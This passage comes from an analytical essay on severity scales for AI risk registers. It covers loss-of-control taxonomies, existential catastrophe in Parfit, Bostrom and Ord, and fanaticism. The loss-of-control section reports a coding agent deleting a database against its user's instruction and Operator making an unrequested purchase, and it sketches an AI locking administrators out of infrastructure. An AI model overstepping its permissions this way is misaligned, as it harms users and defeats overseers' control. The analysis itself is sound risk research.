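Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) take a looser approach in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley. They advise companies and governments to grade potential harms on standardised scales where possible. Their example for deaths starts with 0 to 10 and 11 to 100, and continues from there. They suggest that harm might range from 10 deaths to 10 million, or from $1 million of property damage to many billions.

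They do not write out the full scale, and they say they are not recommending a standard one. If each level were ten times the last, seven levels would reach 10 million deaths. An eighth, open-ended level would run from 10 million deaths to extinction, a factor of 820. That is a tenth as wide as the survey's top level but still much wider than the levels below it. Extending the scale to ten levels would cover everyone alive, and no level above the first would span more than a factor of ten.

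The first level includes both zero deaths and ten, so a harmless software fault and a fatal bus crash would get the same rating. A scale for AI incidents needs to separate the two, because most reported ones kill nobody.

Raman and colleagues also warn that the choice of measure can change which risks people will accept. An organisation that counts lives lost may tolerate a risk it would reject if it measured quality of life. They would let sectors define their own scales, and note that infrastructure damage a rich country could afford might be catastrophic for a poorer one. These are fair points, but separate scales would make it harder to compare risks across sectors, which is the main reason to standardise.

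They want regulators to decide how much harm society will accept, and developers to show that their models stay below that level. For this purpose, the position of the scale's boundaries matters most. If a regulator treats every risk above a certain probability of 10,000 deaths as intolerable, the levels above 10,000 don't affect the decision unless larger disasters have stricter limits on probability. A regulator could, for example, set a much lower limit on the probability of 10 million deaths than on the probability of 10,000.

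### Loss of control by severity and persistence

Another way to divide the top of a scale is to ask how hard it would be to stop the harm. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, use this idea to sort events in which people lose control of an AI system. They define severity as the number of people affected and how badly, and persistence as the difficulty of stopping both the system and the harm it has set off. They distinguish three degrees:

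- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is hard to contain, but containment is possible at a price.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe as possible and permanent, as in human extinction.

The examples of the first degree have already happened. An AI coding system deleted a company's database after its user had told it to change nothing, and OpenAI's Operator, a program that carries out tasks on the web, bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. The example of the second degree is a scenario in which an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure. Hospitals and ports slow drastically, but people eventually take the systems offline and recover.

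The boundary between the first two degrees is based on a 2011 assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security of which kinds of event would matter to the whole country. The assessment set the minimum for a cyberattack on data at $1 billion of losses, which Stix and colleagues adjust to about $1.4 billion for inflation. It used $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. The researchers chose the highest of its economic thresholds, and using the $100 million one would have made the boundary a tenth as high. They do not intend any of the boundaries to be exact.

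The researchers reviewed 130 works to see what other writers mean by loss of control, and found 40 relevant scenarios. Only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. Eight of these were bounded loss of control, and four were strict loss of control, all involving human extinction. None of the 12 fell below the $1.4 billion line, which the researchers take as a reason to exclude everyday failures from the definition.

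This taxonomy separates extinction from everything else, which the six-level scale does not do. But it puts nearly everything else together. The researchers place each scenario on a logarithmic axis from 0 to 100, where 100 stands for $550 trillion:

position = 100 × log₁₀(damage) / log₁₀($550 trillion)

The $1.4 billion threshold corresponds to 62 on the scale, so bounded loss of control runs from 62 to just under 100. In dollars, the top of that range is about 390,000 times the bottom. An outage that costs $2 billion and a pandemic that kills hundreds of millions would both count as bounded, if people could eventually contain the pandemic. Stix and colleagues expect further research to divide this middle category.

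Their use of money also puts a hidden ceiling on the scale, because economic damage stops growing when there is no economy left to lose, much as surface waves stop growing once a fault is long enough. If the death of everyone costs $550 trillion, each life is worth about $67,000. The Department of Transportation's figure of $14.2 million per life would give a total over 200 times as high. A disaster that did $275 trillion of damage, half as much as extinction, would be at 98 on the axis, two points below extinction.

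The second axis, persistence, could have solved this by separating a lasting disaster from a brief one that does the same initial damage. But the scenarios rarely describe persistence in enough detail to measure it, so Stix and colleagues use the same dollar estimate for both axes. Every scenario then lies on the diagonal, and the second axis adds no information. They argue that the two axes are nearly equivalent for these 12 cases. That would not hold for a stable dictatorship run with the help of AI, which might do modest economic damage and last for centuries. They also leave out human disempowerment because it is so uncertain, although it is one of the clearest examples of a permanent loss of control.

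The categories are still useful without the graph. A risk officer can ask whether people could stop the harm once it had begun, and answer without a dollar figure. The answer does not rank the scenarios, though, because the researchers do not estimate how likely any of them is.

### Whether finer levels claim too much precision

The main objection to a longer scale is that assessors don't know enough to use it. They have no record of AI disasters, so a register that puts one imagined catastrophe at level 5 and another at level 6 may look more scientific than it is. An extra level was rejected for the expert survey because it would add too little precision.

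The 1986 Chernobyl disaster shows how hard it can be to assign a level even after an event. About 30 people died in the first few months. A report for the World Health Organization and other UN bodies projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the people with the highest exposure, while other researchers who counted the whole of Europe estimated 30,000 to 60,000. These figures range from level 2 to level 4 on the six-level scale, and experts are even less likely to agree on the level of a disaster that has not happened yet.

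The scales described here require little precision. On the six-level scale, an assessor needs to estimate deaths only to within a factor of 20 at the lowest level and a factor of well over 100 at level 5. Wisakanto and colleagues choose broad levels to avoid the false precision of exact probabilities for unprecedented events.

The width of a level also determines how often a mistake changes the rating. Suppose an assessor's estimate is three times too high, and the true toll is equally likely to be anywhere within its level on a logarithmic scale. The chance that the mistake moves the rating up is

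log(3) / log(w)

where w is the factor that the level spans. This comes to 68% for the fivefold levels of the UK register, 48% for tenfold levels and 24% for levels that span a factor of 100. Very fine levels would therefore create a great deal of noise. Tenfold levels create some, but an error of this size can move the rating by only one level.

The objection is harder to answer when it concerns probability. An assessor can tell without a careful count that extinction would kill more than a million people. But once the top level is split, the assessor needs a separate probability for each part, and opinions on the chance of extinction vary widely, as the 2022 forecasting tournament showed.

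Even a very rough estimate of how many top-level disasters would end in extinction can be better than none. Suppose assessors put the chance of a top-level disaster at 1%, and their guesses at the share that would end in extinction run from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000. The expected deaths from extinction alone are then between 82,000 and 8.2 million. A register that counts every top-level disaster as a million deaths gives 10,000, which is well below even the low end of that hundredfold range.

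This argument holds only for risks that could realistically cause extinction. For a data leak or a biased hiring tool, assessors can leave the highest levels empty without any loss. For other risks, assessors using a scale with a separate extinction level have to state how likely they think extinction is, say one in a million, and a colleague can then dispute that estimate.

Assessors can also spread probabilities over several levels, as the experts in the survey did, or record a range. Wisakanto and colleagues require written reasons and evidence for every rating, and when a team still disagrees after discussion, they take the highest well-justified estimate. This guards against complacency but pushes the results upwards, so an organisation that uses the scores to divide a budget should know which ones depend on a single assessor's high estimate.

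Raman and colleagues also warn that relying on probabilistic assessment alone could lead organisations to concentrate on the dangers whose probability they can meaningfully estimate. They recommend combining it with other methods, including removing a hazard where possible. A developer can deny a model access to laboratory equipment without knowing whether an accident caused by that access would be a level 4 or a level 6.

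### How far organisations use the new scales

Seismologists around the world use moment magnitude, and astronomers update their hazard ratings as new observations arrive. The AI scales have no comparable record of use. Wisakanto and colleagues published theirs with a spreadsheet that companies, evaluators and regulators can fill in, but described it in 2025 as an early version in initial user testing. Specialists from high-risk industries had reviewed the method and liked its explicit treatment of uncertainty. This is evidence that the approach makes sense to experienced people, but not that it has improved anyone's decisions.

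In February 2025, Raman and colleagues called this framework and the graded scales promising and expected both to spread, but said that nobody had yet applied them widely or uniformly to AI. Their opinion is not entirely independent, because Richard Mallah, one of the framework's designers, took part in the workshops that informed their report. Stix and colleagues offer their three degrees as a vocabulary for policymakers but report no case of a policymaker using them.

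The five-level survey rubric has had a larger trial than any of these scales, with hundreds of experts and published ratings, although its top level covers the widest range of outcomes. A similar trial of the six-level scale could be small. The specialists who reviewed that scale asked for practice exercises for assessors to complete before a real assessment. If several teams rated the same scenarios in those exercises, the results would show how often they agreed on the level. Such a trial would probably have exposed the error in the jobs column quickly.

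## Whether extinction is worse in kind, and whether a scale should be bounded

The six-level scale for AI rates extinction no higher than a world war with billions of survivors. Whether that matters depends on the moral question of whether extinction is only the largest possible number of deaths or a different and far greater loss. If it is far greater, there might still be a reason to limit severity, because a harm of almost unlimited size can come first in a register even when its probability is minute and little better than a guess.

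### Parfit's comparison

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the step from 99% to 100% was "very much greater" than the step from peace to 99%. He expected most people to think the opposite, and experiments on a similar question have since supported that prediction.

Counting deaths gives the opposite answer. With today's population, the first step means about 8.1 billion deaths and the second only 82 million. Parfit considered the second step worse because of what the survivors could go on to do. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. Killing the survivors would end a history that the first step had only interrupted. This assumes that they would rebuild. If they could not, the second step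 would be a much smaller loss, because the first would already have destroyed most of humanity's future.

Parfit names two groups who would agree with him for different reasons. Classical utilitarians want the greatest total happiness, and extinction would prevent nearly all the happiness there could ever be. The second group cares more about science, art and progress towards a just world, and expects the highest achievements to come in future centuries.

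The second group is important because the utilitarian reason leads to what Parfit, in the same book, calls the Repugnant Conclusion. If only the sum of happiness matters, an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. A person can reject this conclusion and still think that extinction is far worse than the death of 99% of humanity.

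### From deaths to lost potential

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates how many future lives extinction would prevent. He supposes that a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for another billion years. If each lived for about a century, there would be 10¹⁶ future lives, more than a million for every person now alive. On the shipping industry's logarithmic index, the death of everyone alive scores 12.9, and the loss of 10¹⁶ lives would score 19. His highest estimate, which includes human minds running on computers across the reachable universe, is 10⁵² lives, which would score 55.

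Bostrom also drew a grid that looks like a risk matrix but leaves out probability. One axis is scope: a harm can affect one person, a region or group, the whole world, many generations, or nearly all future generations. The other is severity, which can be imperceptible, endurable or crushing. Among the crushing harms, a fatal car crash is personal, a genocide is local and a short-lived world tyranny is global. An existential catastrophe is crushing for nearly all future generations. The original grid, in Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), had only six cells, and its scope stopped at "global". The two levels of scope added later separate a world tyranny that lasts a decade from one that lasts for ever.

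The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) distinguishes three forms: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, and a world whose civilisation is trapped in a terrible state. In an interview with Fitch, he gives examples of the last two. Survivors of a ruined environment might have to live as foragers for ever, or a totalitarian regime might keep the whole population in "a world in chains".

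On these views, recovery separates the top of the scale from everything below it, whatever the death toll.

However, an assessor cannot know in advance whether humanity will recover. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers someone living just after a totalitarian takeover. If an existential catastrophe must actually deprive humanity of most of its future, that person cannot be sure whether one has happened, because the regime might fall. She suggests defining the term by the loss of expected value instead. On a severity scale, an anchor such as "irreversible" therefore has to mean "recovery is very unlikely", and assessors need to estimate the chance of recovery as well as the damage.

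### Three endpoints without a single order

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, published in October 2026, divides existential catastrophe into three endpoints and gives each its own test:

- **Human extinction** means that no member of *Homo sapiens* is alive. A disaster that kills billions falls short of it if anyone survives.
- **Irreversible civilisational collapse** means that humanity permanently loses the capacity for a viable civilisation, although people may still be alive. A recovery would count even if it produced quite different institutions and technologies from today's.
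- **Permanent human disempowerment** means that people lose meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and every realistic way to regain it. They might remain numerous and prosperous. Handing decisions to AI systems does not qualify as long as people can take those decisions back.

The state of the world is then a vector, a list of three separate descriptions:

state = (biological survival, civilisational capacity, human agency)

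One vector is clearly worse than another only if it is lower on at least one component and higher on none. Extinction is clearly worse than any other outcome because it leaves nothing on all three components. Neither of the other two endpoints is clearly worse than the other. Suppose a few million people live as free foragers in one future, and eight billion live comfortably under machines they can never overrule in another. The first future preserves more agency, but far fewer people and almost none of civilisation.

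An assessor who wanted a ranking would have to score the components and decide how much each one counts. The table does this with invented scores from 0 to 1, where 1 is best:

| Outcome | Survival | Capacity | Agency | Average with equal weights | Average if agency counts for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Permanent collapse | 0.01 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| Permanent disempowerment | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.20 |

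If survival, prosperity and agency are weighted equally, collapse is much worse than disempowerment. If agency gets 80% of the weight and the other two get 10% each, disempowerment is worse. Learning more about either future would not show which weights are right, because the weights express how much a person values agency compared with survival and prosperity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore does not give the vector a numerical severity.

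The vector also says nothing about permanence. Two ruined societies could look the same at first, while only one had kept the knowledge and organisation to rebuild. The study handles this with probabilities:

P(existential) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential without a catastrophe)

Here a catastrophe is a specified civilisation-scale disaster, and Q is the chance that humanity avoids all three endpoints after it. If the chance of a catastrophe is 2% and Q is 95%, the first term is 2% × 5%, or 0.1%. If there is also a 0.1% chance that people lose control gradually, without any disaster, the total is 0.2%. A register that includes existential risk only as the extreme end of a mass-casualty event will omit half of that total.

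Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes one way the second term could arise. AI might contribute to cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and the concentration of wealth. Each of these harms would be serious but limited, yet together they could make one another worse until people lost control of their future. Bales argues only that this is plausible enough to investigate. If it is, a register that rates each harm separately could contain an existential risk with no entry in the top band.

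The same analysis gives reasons to keep the criteria for the extinction category strict. Humans live in widely separated places and differ in how much they depend on infrastructure, so a global disruption need not destroy civilisation, and a collapse need not kill everyone. Many frightening scenarios fall well short of extinction, so an assessor who puts an AI failure in that category should be able to explain what would kill the last survivors as well as the first billion people.

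### The case for counting only people who will exist

Some philosophers reject Parfit's reason altogether. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist lose nothing. This fits how most people think about a couple who decide against having a child. The couple have not wronged the child they might have had, however happy its life would have been.

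If the unborn have no claim to exist, the second step in Parfit's comparison adds only 82 million deaths, about a ninety-ninth as many as the first. On that view, extinction would still be dreadful, since everyone alive would die and their plans and hopes would go unfulfilled, but it would not be worse in kind than other mass deaths.

Person-affecting views have trouble with ordinary choices about the future. A policy that uses up natural resources also changes who meets whom and which children they have. The people who later live in the depleted world would never have existed under a better policy, so it is hard to say the policy made them worse off. Most people still think the policy was wrong. Parfit called this the non-identity problem, and supporters of these views have offered several answers without agreeing on one.

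People who doubt that extinction is especially bad can also disagree with Ord about which outcome is worst. Many of them count the misery of future people as bad but deny that the absence of happy people is a loss. On that view, a permanent tyranny could be worse than extinction. Greaves expects that these doubters would still regard a takeover leading to such a tyranny as an existential catastrophe.

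On the person-affecting view, extinction has a definite size of about 8.2 billion deaths, so a severity scale that counts deaths can include it without a special category. The view gives no reason to start the top band at a million deaths.

### Doubts about the length and quality of the future

A person can accept that future lives matter and still doubt that there will be 10¹⁶ of them. Suppose humanity faces the same chance *r* of extinction in every century. If it survives the present one, the average number of further centuries that it will complete is

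(1 − r) / r

Bostrom describes estimates of 10% to 20% for total existential risk this century as fairly typical. If the risk is 20% in every century, the formula gives four more centuries. If ten billion people live in each, extinction now would prevent about 40 billion future lives. That is a large addition, roughly five times the number of people who would die, but far below a million times.

If the risk later fell to one in a million per century, the average would be almost a million centuries and the loss about 10¹⁶ lives, the same as Bostrom's figure. The disagreement therefore depends on whether the danger will pass. Ord believes it will, and told Fitch that humanity is in the most dangerous period it will ever face. Nobody can check this, and increasingly powerful technology might keep the future dangerous. But even someone who gives the long, safe future only a 1% chance would still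 calculate an expected loss of 10¹⁴ lives.

Doubts about the quality of the future could even make extinction seem better than survival. Greaves notes that some ethical views give preventing suffering strong priority over creating happiness, and that some writers think humanity's effect on other animals makes its early disappearance a good thing overall. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes futures in which vast numbers of artificial minds suffer, which on many views would be worse than no future at all. These arguments are a good reason not to assume that extinction is the worst possible outcome. They give a public body or company much less reason to rate extinction lower, because either would be treating the violent deaths of the people it answers to as an acceptable trade-off.

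### The priority of present harm

The most practical objection is that AI is already harming people. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites a database with over 1,000 incidents in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, including car crashes, discrimination in hiring and lending, and leaks of private data. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* cites an argument for spending on the risks of more limited software before those of a hypothetical superintelligence.

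There is a good case for spending money on present harms. Their victims can be identified and can ask for redress. A company that repairs a biased hiring tool can test whether the repair worked, but it can't measure whether a new safeguard lowered the chance of extinction from 0.2% to 0.19%. Money spent on the hiring tool is therefore less likely to be wasted.

Ord accepts part of this. He told Fitch that humanity usually learns by trial and error, but nobody can run an existential catastrophe a thousand times to find out how often it happens. People therefore have to rely on the best available evidence and reasoning about the future, which scientists find less familiar and comfortable. He also warned that institutions determined never to fail could overreact and so limit humanity's potential in a different way.

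However, all of this concerns how likely extinction is and how much anyone can do about it, which a register records in columns other than severity. An organisation could give extinction the highest severity rating and still spend most of its money on present harms, if it found that its measures against extinction probably did nothing. Giving extinction the same severity as a lawsuit would hide that reasoning from anyone who wanted to challenge it. Work on present harms and work against extinction can also overlap, since on Bales's account some of today's harms are early parts of an existential threat.

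### How a tiny probability can outweigh everything else

Suppose an organisation accepts Bostrom's figure and rates extinction as the loss of 10¹⁶ lives. In the invented register from earlier, risk B was a 0.5% chance of 2 million deaths, or 10,000 expected deaths. An extinction scenario with a probability of one in a trillion would have the same expected deaths. With 10⁵² lives at stake, a scenario could outrank B at a probability of one in 10⁴⁷. Nobody can estimate such probabilities, so the top of the register would depend on which scenarios people could imagine.

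Philosophers call the willingness to accept such rankings fanaticism. In *In defence of fanaticism*, Wilkinson defines it as the view that, however small a probability and however good a certain benefit, some finite prize is so large that the small chance of getting it is better than the certain benefit. He imagines a donor with $2,000 who can either save one person from malaria or fund research with a tiny chance of making endless happy lives possible. The research has the higher expected value, even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

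Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why this is hard to avoid. In their example, a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years and has a 99.9% chance of working. Each later exchange multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every exchange seems worthwhile, but after 50,000 of them her ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and she dies that night.

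There are three possible responses, and Beckstead and Thomas find a serious problem with each. Under a reckless theory, she should make every exchange. Under a timid theory, she should stop at some point, even though the next ticket offers vastly more for a tiny extra risk. The third response is to deny that the last ticket must be better than the first if each ticket is better than the one before.

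Bounded utility is the best-known form of timidity. Suppose extra life adds value only up to a million years. The woman should then stop after the sixth exchange, which gives her a 99.4% chance of a million years, because the seventh adds nothing she values and makes the ticket slightly less likely to work. A severity ceiling has the same form, with deaths in place of years, so the argument against fanaticism seems to support ceilings.

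### The price of a bound

Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of limits on how bad an outcome can be. An extra year of misery does not seem to matter less because many came before it. A limit on losses also encourages gambling. If deaths beyond the first million add nothing to the harm on a scale, the certain death of a million people counts as twice as bad as an even chance of human extinction, so an organisation that followed the scale would choose to risk extinction instead.

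A bound also makes the value of an action depend on events the action cannot affect. If lives far away or long ago already bring the total value close to the limit, helping people here and now adds almost nothing to it. Wilkinson similarly argues that someone who rejects fanaticism may need to know how well the ancient Egyptians lived before deciding what to do today.

An organisation could ignore very small probabilities instead of limiting severity. But Beckstead and Thomas point out that the result would then depend on how finely it describes the outcomes, because anyone can divide a likely event into many slightly different versions, each rare enough to ignore. This is the same problem as accident splitting. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, adds that it is hard to find a rule that dismisses efforts to protect the long-term future without also dismissing seatbelts,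 voting and safer nuclear reactors.

Wilkinson concludes that fanaticism is the least bad option, and doubts that intuitions about small probabilities deserve much trust. He cites research in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in a million chance. That is a fair reason to distrust the feeling that a small risk is negligible, but also to distrust the people whose estimates of such risks a register relies on.

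### Whether the argument supports existing ceilings

Someone who accepts a bound for these reasons doesn't need a low one. If severity is capped at 8.2 billion deaths, the one-in-a-trillion scenario comes to 0.0082 expected deaths, far below the 10,000 from risk B, and no claim about future galaxies can raise that figure. This cap solves the problem even though it is 8,200 times higher than the expert survey's and about two billion times higher than Sakhalin Energy's.

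The worry about fanaticism also applies only to minute probabilities, and the published estimates for AI are not minute. Even the lower figure from the 2022 forecasting tournament, a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, amounts to 31 million expected deaths, counting only people alive today. If that figure were ten times too high, the expected deaths would still be about 3 million. These estimates may be badly wrong, but the argument for taking them seriously does not depend on enormous future populations.

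The philosophical case for a bound shows only that one-in-a-trillion scenarios should not dominate a risk register. It adds nothing to the justifications for existing ceilings, such as the limited damage an oil platform can do.

### Three rules for the top of a scale

An organisation that wants to distinguish extinction without becoming fanatical about it has several options. It could count harm up to a high finite cap. It could put existential risks in a separate category and set a maximum probability for them, with no special priority below that limit. Or it could deal with existential risks before everything else, however unlikely they are. The table compares risk B with an extinction risk at three different probabilities, and shows which one each rule would put first:

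| Rule | Extinction at 1 in 500 | Extinction at 1 in a million | Extinction at 1 in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 8.2 billion deaths | Extinction | B, narrowly | B |
| Separate category, limit of 1 in 100,000 | Extinction | B | B |
| Strict priority | Extinction | Extinction | Extinction |

A high cap needs the smallest change to an ordinary register and lets the organisation weigh extinction against other harms, but somebody has to choose the number. A cap of 8.2 billion deaths gives no weight to future generations. A cap ten times higher gives them some, and it also raises the one-in-a-million risk from 8,200 expected deaths, just below B, to 82,000, well above it. The organisation would also have to convert a permanent dictatorship into an equivalent number of deaths, which requires the same disputed weights as the vector. Anything worse than the cap, such as a future full of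 suffering, would get no extra weight.

With a separate category, each of the three endpoints can have its own limit, and nobody has to say how many deaths a lost future is worth. But under such a limit, a risk of 1.1 in 100,000 would take priority over everything else while a risk of 0.9 in 100,000 would get no special priority, although no assessor could detect the difference. A risk exactly at the limit still means 82,000 expected deaths, eight times as many as B. The limit also has to cover the organisation's total existential risk, or teams could meet it by splitting one danger into several entries. A war that killed 99% of people would fall outside the category if the survivors seemed likely to recover.

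It is also difficult to show that a risk is below such a limit. Bostrom argues that when an analysis gives a very low probability, most of the real risk may come from the chance that the analysis is wrong. Suppose engineers calculate a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction, but there is a 1% chance that their reasoning is seriously flawed and, if it is, a 1% chance of extinction. The overall risk is then about 1 in 10,000, ten times the limit. A regulator that accounted for such errors might never approve anything, but the calculated figures mean very little if it ignores them.

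Strict priority removes the need for a cap or a limit, and it would stop a company from accepting a slightly higher chance of extinction in return for profit. But it is also the clearest form of fanaticism, because it would put a measure that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a trillion ahead of one that halved risk B and prevented 5,000 expected deaths. Almost any action might slightly change the chance of extinction, so ordinary disasters would matter only through their speculative effects on it. Bostrom comes close to this view when he suggests that saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter more for its indirect effect on existential risk than for the lives themselves.

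Bostrom's maxipok principle is to maximise the probability of an outcome without an existential catastrophe. He presents it as a rule of thumb rather than an absolute rule, meant for people who want to benefit humanity as a whole, and says there are clearly other moral ends. Kokotajlo likewise calls it naive to put extinction before everything else when the odds are one in a quadrillion.

Strict priority suits a risk register particularly badly because it relies most on the estimates that assessors are least able to make. The other two rules can work together. A developer could use a probability limit to decide whether to build or release a system, and a high cap to decide which safeguards to pay for first. The developer would then still have a reason to reduce an extinction risk just under the limit.
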